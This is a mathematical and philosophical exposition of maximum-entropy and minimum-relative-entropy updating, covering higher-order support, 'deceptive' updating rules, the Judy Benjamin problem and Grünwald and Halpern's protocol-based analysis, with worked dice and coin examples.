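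Uncertainty about F can matter even when the best estimate of F is the prior mean. Suppose one expert reports that the mean of the three-sided die is 1.5, another reports 2.5, and the player thinks each is equally likely to be right. Averaging the two MRE posteriors gives (.366, .268, .366). If she averaged the reports first, she would use a mean of 2 and keep 1/3 on each face. MRE lowers the probability of face 2 whichever expert is right. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony based an objection to Jaynes's method on this effect.

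Caticha accepts the average of the posteriors for someone who knows that the mean score is the relevant quantity for this die. He rejects it for someone who knows nothing about the die, because she could equally well have labelled the faces differently and averaged over the unknown mean of those labels, which would have lowered the probability of a different face.

Putting a distribution on F therefore does not change how f is chosen. In the NASA calculation, every candidate is an exponential in the score. More tosses would narrow the range of means, but even an exact mean of 2.5 is compatible with any set of chances between (1/4, 0, 3/4) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). But if the player has the full record, she can compare the counts of 1s, 2s and 3s with the exponential form and reject it if they do not fit.

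## Can the rule be reproduced by conditioning on the constraint?

A player can condition on "the expected score is 4.5" only if she enlarges her space of possibilities to include the value of the mean and assigns higher-order probabilities to its possible values. In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony proved that conditioning in such a space can match maximum entropy at every mean only if she was certain in advance that the mean would be the one her prior implied.

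### What conditioning would require

Suppose the player holds a sealed note with the expected value of f written on it. Let μ(r) be her probability that the value is r, and let p_r be the MRE posterior for that value. If MRE agrees with conditioning, p_r(x) is also her present probability of outcome x given that the value is r. The law of total probability then requires, for every outcome x,

q(x) = Σ μ(r) p_r(x)

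with an integral in place of the sum if r is continuous. Before she opens the note, her probability for each outcome must equal the average of the probabilities she might have afterwards. Gaifman and Vasudevan say that μ supports an updating method if it satisfies this equation and gives some probability to values that would change her mind.

Conditioning on ordinary events always passes this test. If a player is about to learn whether a fair die landed odd or even, her probability of a 6 will become either 0 or 1/3, which average to 1/6. MRE also passes when the constraint fixes the probability of a single event. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of .4 may think an expert is equally likely to tell her .1 or .7, which average to .4.

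### A three-sided die

The trouble starts when f has three values. Take a die with faces 1, 2 and 3 and a uniform prior. With t = exp(λ), the MRE posterior is proportional to 1, t and t², so the probability of face 2 is

t/(1 + t + t²) = 1/(1 + t + 1/t)

The sum t + 1/t is at least 2, and it equals 2 only when t = 1. The posterior probability of face 2 is therefore at most 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only when r = 2. An average of these probabilities can equal 1/3 only if all the weight is on r = 2. So the player must have been certain that the note would contain her prior mean, and she would learn nothing from it.

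The shortfall can be large. In terms of the mean, the probability of face 2 is

p_r(2) = [√(4 − 3(r − 2)²) − 1]/3

If she thinks every mean between 1 and 3 is equally likely, her possible posteriors average to (.382, .236, .382), but she now gives each face a probability of .333.

Friedman's *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* (1973) states the objection generally. A probability is already too high if the person who holds it knows that new information of a certain kind can never raise it but may well lower it. In the original example, a person knows only the possible energy levels of a physical system, starts by giving them equal probabilities, and expects to learn the mean energy. Here λ is minus the inverse temperature, so being certain that λ is zero means being certain that the system is infinitely hot.

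Replacing the uniform prior with the average, (.382, .236, .382), does not remove the problem. If the player then learns that the mean is 2.5, MRE gives (.152, .195, .652), but the average was calculated by assuming that a mean of 2.5 would lead to (.116, .268, .616).

### Shimony's generalisation

The 1971 proof applied only when some outcome's value of f equalled the prior mean. It therefore did not cover an ordinary die, whose prior mean of 3.5 matches no face. *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (Shimony, 1973) pointed out that relabelling the 6 as a 9 would raise the mean to 4, so the proof would apply. It then proved the result without this restriction, for any f with at least three distinct values.

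His proof also works for uneven priors. Each mean has its own λ, so one can treat μ as a distribution over λ. Dividing the averaging equation by q(x) leaves the requirement that g(f(x)) = 1 for every outcome, where

g(s) = ∫ [exp(λs)/Z(λ)] dμ(λ)

The second derivative of g is the average of λ² exp(λs)/Z(λ), which is positive unless λ is certain to be zero. The graph of g therefore bends upwards everywhere, so g can equal 1 at no more than two points. If f has three values, g cannot equal 1 at all of them. Allowing the two extreme means, where λ is infinite, does not help, because their posteriors give no probability to outcomes where f lies between its extremes.

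For the ordinary die, suppose the player thinks the note is equally likely to give a mean of 2.5 or 4.5. The two posteriors average to .201 for each of faces 1 and 6, .159 for each of faces 2 and 5, and .140 for each of faces 3 and 4. The player should therefore not be giving each face 1/6.

### Is certainty about the mean so bad?

The physicist Arthur Hobson defended the conclusion. He took the unknown quantity to be the average of f over an endless series of trials and applied MaxEnt to whole sequences of trials rather than to a single trial. This makes the trials independent, so by the law of large numbers the long-run average of a die is certain to be 3.5. Hobson thought this reasonable for anyone whose data do not link one trial to another. In his view, if the die turned out to be loaded, that person's data had been incomplete.

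Shimony replied that the die's centre of mass could lie anywhere inside the cube, and that when it lies nearer one face, the opposite face comes up more often. To be certain that the long-run average is 3.5, a person must give probability zero to every position that would change that average, and these positions fill most of the die. Jaynes wanted people to acknowledge what they do not know, so he should not want them to rule out a loaded die without evidence. Hobson could answer that using the same die every time already links the trials, but then his theorem no longer covers dice. Shimony's own result would still apply, because it does not assume unlinked trials.

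The certainty causes no problem for someone who knows that the die is fair. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used this case in 1985 to derive MaxEnt from conditioning. He enlarged the space to long sequences of trials and conditioned on their average. By the conditional limit theorem, any one trial then has the MaxEnt distribution. Four tosses of a fair three-sided die are enough to show how conditioning satisfies the averaging requirement when MRE does not.

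| Average of four tosses | Sequences (of 81) | Chance that a toss picked from the four is a 2 | MRE for that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 or 2.75 | 8 | .250 | .174 |
| 1.5 or 2.5 | 20 | .300 | .268 |
| 1.75 or 2.25 | 32 | .375 | .318 |
| 2 | 19 | .368 | .333 |
| Weighted average | | .333 | .287 |

Learning that the average was exactly 2 raises the chance of a 2 from .333 to .368, because an average of 2 is more likely when middle faces came up. Such increases offset the decreases at more extreme averages. MRE produces decreases but no increases to offset them, because it leaves the prior unchanged whenever the prior already satisfies the constraint.

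With N tosses, the MRE column falls short of 1/3 by roughly 1/(6N) on average. The two methods therefore converge as the series grows, but the average of the tosses also becomes more certain to be close to 2. Seidenfeld objected that this makes the agreement Skyrms described trivial, since it depends on a model in which the player already knows the long-run average. I think "trivial" is too strong, because the theorem correctly describes what a surprising record of fair tosses would look like. But it does not show how a player who doubts the die should revise their beliefs.

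Suppose that player treats her tosses as exchangeable, meaning that her probability for a sequence of results does not depend on their order. After each record of tosses, she takes its average as the expected score and predicts the next toss by MaxEnt, as Jaynes did with his die. Seidenfeld also proved that no exchangeable distribution yields these predictions by conditioning.

The three-sided die shows why. If the first toss lands on 1, the record's mean is 1, so she would be certain that the next toss will also be a 1. Her probability that the second toss is a 2, averaged over the three possible first tosses, would be 1/9, not 1/3. For a longer record, the average prediction can equal 1/3 only if the record's mean is certain to be 2. But an exchangeable sequence that can continue forever is a mixture of independent tosses with unknown chances. Its mean after N tosses is certain to be 2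 only if every toss is certain to be a 2, which contradicts the probability of 1/3. This argument relies on the constraint rule that Uffink (1996) questions.

### Deceptive updating

All these results assume that the player has probabilities for the possible means. Gaifman and Vasudevan consider this a substantial assumption and look for a fault in the rule that does not depend on it. They call an updating method deceptive, for a given prior and family of constraints, if one particular event becomes less probable whenever the method changes the prior.

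On an ordinary die with a uniform prior, {2, 3, 4, 5} is such an event. Its probability is 2/3 at a mean of 3.5. It falls to .650 at a mean of 4, .598 at 4.5, .501 at 5 and .333 at 5.5, with the same values for means equally far below 3.5. To prove that it always falls, write the posterior weights as 1, t, t², t³, t⁴ and t⁵. Then

1 + t⁵ − (t + t⁴) = (1 − t)(1 − t⁴)

1 + t⁵ − (t² + t³) = (1 − t²)(1 − t³)

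Both products are positive unless t = 1. Faces 1 and 6 together are therefore more probable than faces 2 and 5 together, and more probable than faces 3 and 4 together, so they have more than a third of the total probability.

Gaifman and Vasudevan imagine an agent, Ann, who knows this and can pay to see the mean. If she would pay anything, she must think the mean might differ from 3.5. She then knows that her probability for {2, 3, 4, 5} may fall but cannot rise, so it should already be below 2/3. If she would pay nothing, she must be sure that the information will not change her beliefs.

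They also turn the argument into bets. Ann stakes $1 on {2, 3, 4, 5} at her present odds, so she wins 50 cents if the event occurs. Once she knows the mean, she stakes 50 cents against the event at her new odds. If the score is 2, 3, 4 or 5, the bets cancel out. If the score is 1 or 6 and the mean is 4.5, she loses her dollar and wins back only 74 cents. If the mean is 3.5, she breaks even whatever the score. So she can never gain from the pair of bets, and she loses whenever the mean is not 3.5 and the score is 1 or 6.

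Some philosophers reject arguments that combine bets made at different times, because a person may learn other things in between. Gaifman and Vasudevan reply that an updating method is a default, which Ann may depart from if she has further relevant information, but not merely because time has passed. They also construct a version of the argument in which she accepts every bet at the outset, and some are called off depending on the mean. That version assumes she is willing to bet now at the odds her method would give her later.

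### Which quantities make the rule deceptive?

Not every f has this effect. Gaifman and Vasudevan prove that one condition is necessary for deceptiveness under a uniform prior and that another is sufficient.

The necessary condition is that some event, other than the whole space, has the same average value of f as the whole space. As λ moves away from zero, an event's probability changes at a rate equal to the covariance between f and the event. An event whose average is above the overall mean therefore becomes more probable when the required mean is raised slightly, and one whose average is below it becomes more probable when the required mean is lowered slightly. Only an event with the same average as the whole space can lose probability whether the required mean is raised or lowered.

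For sufficiency, the event must also form an interval, containing every outcome whose f lies between two limits. The event {2, 3, 4, 5} meets both conditions. A short proof compares the graph of exp(λf) with a straight line that meets it at the event's lowest and highest values of f, or with a tangent if the event has only one value. The graph is on or below the line inside the interval and above it outside. The event and the remaining outcomes have the same average f, so the line has the same average height over both. The average of exp(λf) is therefore lower over the event than over the remaining outcomes, so the event loses probability. Gaifman and Vasudevan leave uneven priors to future work, but this proof also covers them, with averages weighted by the prior.

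Between the two conditions there is a gap. As an example of a quantity that is not deceptive, Gaifman and Vasudevan give one with the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. The example is mistaken. The overall mean is 11/3, and so is the average of 2, 4 and 5. The total weight of the other three outcomes exceeds the weight of these by

t(t − 1)²(t⁴ + 2t³ + 2t² + t + 1)

which is positive unless t = 1. So {2, 4, 5} drops below 1/2 at every mean except 11/3, even though it is not an interval. Replacing the 7 with an 8 repairs the example. The mean becomes 23/6, and no smaller set of outcomes can have that average, because k of them would need a total of 23k/6, which is not a whole number for any k below 6.

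With the values 1 to 5 and 8, every event can gain probability at some mean, and Ann's pair of bets cannot exploit the player. But f still has more than two values, so by Shimony's theorem no μ supports the rule. A deceptive rule never has higher-order support, because an average of numbers that are sometimes lower than q(A) and never higher cannot equal q(A). The converse is false, since the rule in this example lacks higher-order support but is not deceptive.

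The interval condition cannot be relaxed to require only that the event exclude the outcomes with the highest and lowest f, although Gaifman and Vasudevan suggest that it might be. For the values 0, 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10, the event {1, 9} has the right average and excludes both extremes, yet constraining the mean to 8 raises its probability from .333 to about .346.

### Denying that the constraint is an event

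The earliest replies tried to show that there was no conflict. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, observed that "the expected value is the midpoint" and "I have no reason to prefer any value" lead to the same distribution, and concluded that the two statements have the same meaning. Friedman answered that the first statement gives a definite piece of information, while the second reports having none. His complaint was, in any case, about expected values other than the midpoint.

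Gage and Hestenes argued that a uniform prior already implies an expected energy equal to the average of the levels. Friedman agreed, but denied that a person must be certain that she will keep this estimate whatever she learns.

P. M. Williams instead denied that an MRE posterior is a conditional probability of the prior. If it is not, the law of total probability does not require the posteriors to average to the prior. This reply is consistent, but it implies that conditioning on the constraint does not reproduce the rule. It also leaves a difficulty for anyone who has probabilities for the possible means. She can condition on the mean in her enlarged space or apply MRE to her probabilities for the faces, and the results will generally differ.

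Friedman and Shimony had anticipated a related defence, that the proposition about the expected value has no well-defined probability. They thought it promising but wanted a principled account of which propositions have probabilities. Jaynes agreed that this proposition has none ("Of course it cannot be") but dismissed the request for a general account. In his view, one need only specify the propositions and the sample space precisely enough to make the problem determinate.

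This is a fair criticism of the 1971 argument, which never made entirely clear what a person learns when she learns a "posterior expected value". It is weaker when the quantity is a plain fact, such as the average number written on the balls in an urn. A person can have an opinion about that average before she learns it, and once she knows it, she should use it as her expected value for the number on a ball drawn at random.

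Friedman also questioned whether any finite amount of evidence could fix an expected value exactly, as the constraint requires. He considered replacing the exact value with a range, but the conflict then disappears only if the range is certain to include the prior mean, in which case the prior never changes.

None of these defences answers the charge of deceptiveness. The charge applies as long as Ann works out what her rule does and admits that the mean might not be 3.5, even if she has no probability for any particular mean.

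### Supposing and learning

Skyrms later proposed that maximum entropy is a method for supposing, not for updating. Someone who supposes that a fair die has a mean of 4.5 asks what the probabilities would be if it did, keeping them as close as possible to her actual ones. Her answers to such questions need not average to her present probabilities, because she does not expect to adopt any of them. So the middle faces can lose probability under every supposition without giving anyone a way to win money from her.

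Treating the rule as a theory of supposition removes both objections but gives up the rule's main claim. The player who trusts her source and learns that the mean is 4.5 wants to know what to believe, and a theory of supposition does not establish that her new beliefs should match the supposed ones.

### Knowing that the mean matters

Caticha averages the MaxEnt distributions over the possible means only for someone who knows that the mean score is relevant. She already knows something about the die, so her probability for face 2 should be below 1/3 from the start. Likewise, someone who knows that a physical system is in thermal equilibrium knows something about it, even if the temperature is unknown. A person who knows nothing about the system therefore has no reason to conclude that it is infinitely hot.

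For the person who knows that the mean matters, this fully restores consistency. She has a probability for each λ and a distribution over the faces given λ, and both obey the ordinary rules. But she updates by conditioning. If she begins with every mean equally likely, her probabilities for the faces are (.382, .236, .382), and learning that the mean is 2.5 changes them to (.116, .268, .616). Applying MRE to those initial probabilities would give (.152, .195, .652). To get the right answer from MRE, she has to apply it to the joint distribution of λ and the face, where it reduces to conditioning.

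The reply does not cover a player who has no reason to think the mean is relevant but knows that someone is about to tell her its value. Caticha would have her keep 1/3 on each face until she hears the value, and then maximise entropy with that value as a constraint. She can foresee that face 2 will lose probability unless the value is exactly 2, so Gaifman and Vasudevan's argument applies to her. She could escape it by treating the promise of a report as evidence that the mean matters, but a promise to report the mean under some other labelling of the faces would then lead her to lower the probability of a different face of the same die.

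Gaifman and Vasudevan's own defence of Jaynes is that he starts afresh instead of committing in advance to reweight his current beliefs by MRE, so a bettor has no commitment to exploit. Jaynes also needs physical grounds for constraining the mean score, and for the die these grounds already imply that {2, 3, 4, 5} has a probability of at most 2/3.

The defence saves Jaynes's position by limiting where it applies. He can no longer offer maximum entropy to someone who has an expected value but no theory of where it came from. He also has no rule for someone who still trusts her old distribution and wants to adjust it, which is the case minimum relative entropy was meant to handle.

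## What happens when the constraint is a conditional probability?

People often learn how likely one thing is if another is true. MRE can use such information because "the probability of B given A is c" is a moment constraint. Let f be 1 − c on outcomes in both A and B, −c on outcomes in A but not B, and 0 outside A. Then

E[f] = p(A and B) − c p(A)

and this is zero when p(A and B) is the fraction c of p(A). (It is also zero if p(A) = 0, but MRE never picks that solution when the prior gives positive probability to A with B and to A without B.)

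Suppose the constraint sets P(B | A) to c. Updating by minimum relative entropy then lowers the total probability of A whenever c differs from the prior value of P(B | A), even though the constraint only specifies how the probability of A divides between B and not-B.

### The Judy Benjamin problem

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1981), whose *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* borrows the heroine of the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, gets lost with her patrol during war games. Blue and Red territory each contain a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. She radios her headquarters, and before the radio gives out, the duty officer tells her that he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but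 that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its Headquarters area.

Here A is Red territory and f is 1/4 in Red Headquarters, −3/4 in Red Second Company and 0 in Blue. The values of f in the two Red areas differ by 1, so λ multiplies the odds between them by exp(λ). Those odds have to go from even to 3 to 1, which gives λ = ln 3. The unnormalised weights are .329 for Red Headquarters, .110 for Red Second Company and .500 for Blue. Dividing by their sum, .939, gives

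.351, .117, .533

Van Fraassen's method is correct, but he printed .532 for Blue when the exact value is .5327. The officer admitted not knowing which territory Judy was in, yet Judy is now more confident that she is in friendly territory. Van Fraassen found it hard not to suspect her of "wishful thinking".

Most people think Blue should stay at 1/2. Grove and Halpern (1997) report in *Probability Update* that van Fraassen put the question to many seminar and conference audiences, who overwhelmingly answered 3/8 for Red Headquarters, 1/8 for Red Second Company and 1/4 for each Blue area. This distribution also meets the constraint, but its relative entropy to the prior is 0.065, slightly above the MRE posterior's 0.063, so MRE does not select it.

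### Why A never gains

The chain rule for relative entropy gives the general answer. Let D be the relative entropy of the new distribution within A to the old one:

D = c ln[c/q(B|A)] + (1 − c) ln[(1 − c)/(1 − q(B|A))]

The constraint does not restrict the proportions outside A, so MRE leaves them alone. The total relative entropy is then

p(A) ln[p(A)/q(A)] + (1 − p(A)) ln[(1 − p(A))/(1 − q(A))] + p(A) D

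Only p(A) remains to choose. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p(A)/(1 − p(A)) = exp(−D) × q(A)/(1 − q(A))

MRE therefore multiplies the odds on A by exp(−D). Since D is never negative, the probability of A cannot rise, and it stays the same only if D is zero, meaning that the person already believed what she was told. For Judy, D is .131 and exp(−D) is .877, so her odds on Red fall from 1 to .877 and her probability for Red falls from .5 to .467.

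The probability of A falls because of the last term of the total, p(A)D. Changing the proportions within A adds D to the relative entropy for each unit of probability in A, so moving a small amount ε out of A reduces this term by εD. Changing the probability of A also adds relative entropy, but only in proportion to ε². The reduction is larger than the addition when ε is small enough, so minimizing relative entropy always moves some probability out of A.

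The derivation works for any information about the distribution within A. For example, a player with a fair die might learn that the average of the low scores, 1 to 3, is 2.2, but nothing about how likely a low score is. Then D is 0.030, and her probability of a low score falls from .5 to .492. In the earlier example of subset independence, she also learned the total probability of the low scores, so the update could not change it.

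In the 1980s, Teddy Seidenfeld proved the result for conditional probabilities in general. MRE therefore has no higher-order support for such constraints and is deceptive in the sense defined earlier, since Judy knows before the officer speaks that her probability for Blue can rise but not fall.

### Apples and pears

Gaifman and Vasudevan show how odd this is when the conditional probability is a plain fact. Abe is about to draw a fruit at random from a bag of apples and pears, some of them expensive. He has no probabilities yet and plans to choose them by MaxEnt once he learns what fraction of the apples are expensive. He will give an apple a probability of 1/2 if the fraction is 1/2, and less than 1/2 otherwise. He therefore prefers to bet on a pear merely because he knows he will learn the fraction.

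If Abe asks about the pears instead, he will end up favouring apples. He can therefore decide which bet to prefer by choosing his question, before he hears anything about the bag's contents. Gaifman and Vasudevan object that the availability of the information has an effect before Abe knows the fraction of apples that are expensive, though they allow that the fraction itself may be relevant to the number of apples. They attribute the effect to MRE making new information matter as little as possible, since a fact about apples matters less if there are fewer apples.

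### The argument from certainty

P. M. Williams gave the main reason to distrust the popular answer, in correspondence that van Fraassen acknowledged in a footnote. Suppose the officer had said that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters area. She seems to learn from this that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on that removes one of four equally likely areas and leaves Blue territory with probability 2/3.

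The formula gives the same result. At c = 1, D is −ln q(B|A), so MRE multiplies the odds on A by q(B|A), as conditioning does when it removes the part of A outside B. As c rises from 1/2 to 1, the MRE probability of Blue increases smoothly from 1/2 to 2/3.

| c | .50 | .75 | .875 | .95 | .99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue under MRE | .500 | .533 | .578 | .621 | .654 | .667 |

Someone who keeps the probability of Blue at 1/2 for every c below 1, but conditions at c = 1, has to accept a sudden jump in that probability. Van Fraassen thought continuity might provide the further justification MRE needed. Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, compares the case c = 1 with a puzzle in which a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and has to decide, on waking, how probable heads is.

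In 1986 van Fraassen, R. I. G. Hughes and Gilbert Harman returned to the problem in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers, Continued*. They set out principles for an updating rule, and the first requires the rule to agree with conditioning at c = 0 and c = 1. According to Grove and Halpern, van Fraassen's later papers endorsed relative entropy together with a family of similar rules, none of which keeps the probability of Blue at 1/2.

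The measures D_η, introduced earlier as alternatives to relative entropy, show how much room that first principle leaves. Minimising D_η multiplies the odds on A by

[Σ p(x|A)^(1+η) q(x|A)^(−η)]^(−1/η)

where the sum runs over the outcomes in A.

| Measure to minimise | Blue at c = 3/4 | Blue as c approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, η = 1 | .556 | .667 |
| Relative entropy, η = 0 | .533 | .667 |
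| η = −1/2 | .517 | .667 |
| Reversed, D(q‖p), η = −1 | .500 | .500 |

Every measure with η above −1 agrees with conditioning at c = 1 and raises the probability of Blue at c = 3/4. Williams's argument therefore supports a rise but not the specific figure of .533. That figure also requires the argument for the logarithm, which is based on independent systems rather than on Judy's problem.

### Holding Red fixed

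The reversed relative entropy, also shown in the table, gives the popular answer. It weights the penalty for changing the proportions within A by q(A) instead of p(A). Judy's prior fixes q(A), so she cannot reduce the penalty by moving probability out of Red.

Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, defend a solution of this kind. Drawing on the philosopher Richard Bradley, they argue that Jeffrey conditioning can handle the case after all. Judy applies it to three events, Red Headquarters, Red Second Company and Blue, with new probabilities of 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2. They show that minimising a particular distance function gives the same revision. In the version published in *Mind* in 2011, they also extend the approach to functions that allow for how firmly a person holds different propositions.

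Jeffrey conditioning needs a new probability for every event in the partition, and the officer did not supply one for Blue. Judy has to add the assumption that Blue's probability stays at 1/2. That may be reasonable, but then her assumption determines the answer, and the updating rule only applies it.

The reversed measure has two drawbacks as a general rule. It made two unconnected coins dependent in the earlier example. It also fails when new information rules out an outcome that had positive prior probability, because D(q‖p) is then infinite for every candidate p and cannot rank them. This is the simplest case of learning, and conditioning handles it well.

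### Conditioning on what headquarters believes

Grove and Halpern reach 1/2 without measuring closeness. They point out that van Fraassen treats the officer's words as an instruction to Judy about what her probabilities should be. Grove and Halpern treat the words as a true report of what headquarters believes, and let Judy condition on that report in a larger space.

Their model makes five assumptions. Headquarters has a probability distribution over the four areas. Before the message, Judy's beliefs about that distribution are uniform over the possible probabilities of Red Headquarters, Red Second Company and one Blue area, which determine the fourth. Headquarters can send only messages that state the probability of Red Headquarters given Red, and it sends the one that matches its beliefs. Judy treats the stated number as accurate to within some small ε, so the message has positive probability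 and she can condition on it. She trusts headquarters, so her probability for each area is her expectation of headquarters' probability for it.

Let r be the probability headquarters gives to Red, and s the probability it gives to Red Headquarters given Red. Under the uniform prior, r and s are independent, so learning s gives Judy no information about r, whose expected value is 1/2 before and after the message. The probability of Blue stays at 1/2 for every c, including c = 1. Grove and Halpern reject the step on which Williams's argument depends, because headquarters' near-certainty about s differs from the information that Judy is not in Red Second Company.

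The result depends on which quantity the officer rounds. Judy could take his message to mean that the left side of the moment constraint, r(s − c), is within ε of zero. Smaller values of r satisfy this more easily, so she would give them more weight. The density of r changes from 6r(1 − r) to 2(1 − r), and the probability of Blue rises to 2/3 for every c between 0 and 1, even for c = 1/2, which she already believed. An officer who quotes a probability of 3/4 is more naturally rounding s, so Grove and Halpern's choice suits the story. But the two readings give different answers even though they describe the same event in the limit as ε shrinks to zero.

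Grove and Halpern present their assumptions as reasonable but not compulsory. Judy might think, for example, that headquarters would have sent some other kind of message if it had known more. In that case, the fact that it sent this one is also evidence. Grove and Halpern concede that a larger space can be hard to choose and to compute with, which makes a mechanical rule like MRE attractive, but they doubt that any such rule is satisfactory in general.

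### Defences of the entropy answer

The philosopher Stefan Lukits takes the other side in *Information theory and partial belief reasoning* (2016). He argues that the entropy principles generalise Bayesian norms without conflicting with them, and he answers a collection of supposed counterexamples. He limits his defence to people who have a single precise probability for each proposition.

He offers an independent way to make Judy's problem exact. He divides the map into many small cells of equal area, considers every set of cells in which Red Headquarters cells outnumber Red Second Company cells by three to one, and treats all such sets as equally likely. When the cells are very small, a typical set contains half of the Blue cells, about 61 percent of the Red Headquarters cells and about 20 percent of the Red Second Company cells, so Blue makes up about .551 of it. As the required ratio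 grows without limit, Blue's share approaches 2/3.

This argument for expecting Blue's probability to rise does not use relative entropy, but its result differs from MRE's .533, so it supports the direction of the change and not its size. It also assumes that all the permitted sets of cells are equally likely, and nothing in the officer's message suggests that Judy should treat them that way.

Anubav Vasudevan, who with Gaifman had criticised the rule, offered an analysis in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) meant to make sense of the fall in Red's probability. Randall McCutcheon responded in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (2019), which he posted before the journal issue containing Vasudevan's paper appeared.

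### How the officer chooses his message

Even the case c = 1 is less clear than Williams's argument suggests. Suppose the officer knows where Judy is. If she asks whether she is in Red Second Company and he answers no, conditioning correctly gives Blue 2/3. Now suppose instead that he always names a Red area she is not in, and tosses a coin to choose between the two if she is in Blue. He says, "You are not in Red Second Company." He was certain to say this if she is in Red Headquarters, which has prior probability 1/4, and had an even chance of saying it if she is in Blue, which has prior probability 1/2. Each possibility contributes 1/4 to the total probability of his saying it, so Blue stays at 1/2.

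The wording is the same in both cases, but the protocol, meaning the procedure that produced it, is different. The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A host who knows where a car is opens one of the doors without it, and contestants go wrong if they condition only on the car not being behind that door.

In *Updating Probabilities* (2003), which has the same title as Caticha and Giffin's paper, Grünwald and Halpern ask when a person can ignore the protocol. They compare updating in a "naive" space, which contains only the possible states of the world, with conditioning in a "sophisticated" space, which also records what the person observes. By their standard, an update is right if the two results agree. They assume finitely many states, a world that does not change, and a single accurate observation.

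When a person observes that the true state is in a set U, ordinary conditioning is right if and only if the person was equally likely to make that observation in every state in U that had positive probability. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. It holds for every protocol only if the possible observations never overlap. "Not Red Second Company" and "not Red Headquarters" overlap in Blue, and no protocol that uses both messages makes conditioning right for both. If the officer gives the first message with probability s when Judy is in Blue, hearing it should change her probability for Blue to 2s/(1 + 2s). This equals 2/3, the value conditioning gives, only if s = 1, and then the officer gives the second message only when she is in Red.

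A similar condition applies to Jeffrey conditioning. An observation here assigns new probabilities to the events in a partition, and it is accurate if those probabilities are correct given that observation. Jeffrey conditioning is right if, within each event, every state with positive probability was equally likely to lead to that observation. Grünwald and Halpern describe a process that guarantees this when all the observations use the same partition. It first selects an observation, then an event with the probability the observation assigns to it, and finally a state within that event, using proportions that do not depend on the observation.

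### A simple setting where MRE fails

For MRE, Grünwald and Halpern prove a negative result about reports that give probabilities to two overlapping events, U₁ and U₂. Besides finitely many states and a single observation, they assume:

- Some states are in both events, some only in U₁, some only in U₂ and some in neither.
- Every state has positive prior probability.
- There are exactly two possible reports, and each has positive probability.
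- Each report gives U₁ and U₂ probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and these are correct given that report.

Grünwald and Halpern call a report Jeffrey-like if imposing one of its two probabilities by MRE already produces the other. If either report is not Jeffrey-like, MRE cannot agree with conditioning in the sophisticated space for both reports. For a given prior, the Jeffrey-like reports have zero area in the square of possible pairs of probabilities, so they conclude that MRE essentially never gives the right results in this setting.

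Two coins illustrate the theorem. A player thinks they are fair and independent, and expects to hear one of two equally likely reports, either that each coin has a .7 chance of heads or that each has a .3 chance. MRE keeps the coins independent, so two heads would have probability .49 after the first report and .09 after the second. These average to .29, but her present probability is .25. Conditioning could give .49 after the first report only if it gave .01 after the second, because the two must average to .25. The Jeffrey-like reports for these coins are those that leave at least one coin's chance of heads at .5.

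The proof generalises this calculation. For each report, MRE multiplies the weights of states in U₁ by one factor and those in U₂ by another, so the weights of states in both events are multiplied by both factors. The posteriors can average to the prior only if a factor above 1 under one report is matched by a factor below 1 under the other. If both factors differ from 1 under one report, the changes in the two events can cancel on average, but the extra effect in the overlap has the same sign under both reports, so it cannot cancel.

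This result depends on there being only two possible reports. Suppose the player might also hear (.7, .3) or (.3, .7), so that there are four equally likely reports. After each one, MRE gives two heads a probability of .49, .09, .21 or .21. These average to .25, as do the probabilities of each of the other three outcomes. MRE now agrees exactly with conditioning, although none of the reports is Jeffrey-like. This protocol arises naturally when two people each examine one coin and their findings are unrelated. The theorem shows that a player cannot trust MRE without considering what else she might have heard, but it does not show that MRE is wrong for almost every report about overlapping events.

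Grünwald and Halpern also accept that MRE is nearly right when the information is the average of a large sample, because of the conditional limit theorem. Where neither MRE nor Jeffrey conditioning suits the protocol, they suggest that ignoring the extra information may be better. They admit that the sophisticated space can be just as hard to use. Before she called, Judy is unlikely to have listed everything headquarters might say, and she could not have known which possibilities mattered until she heard the reply.
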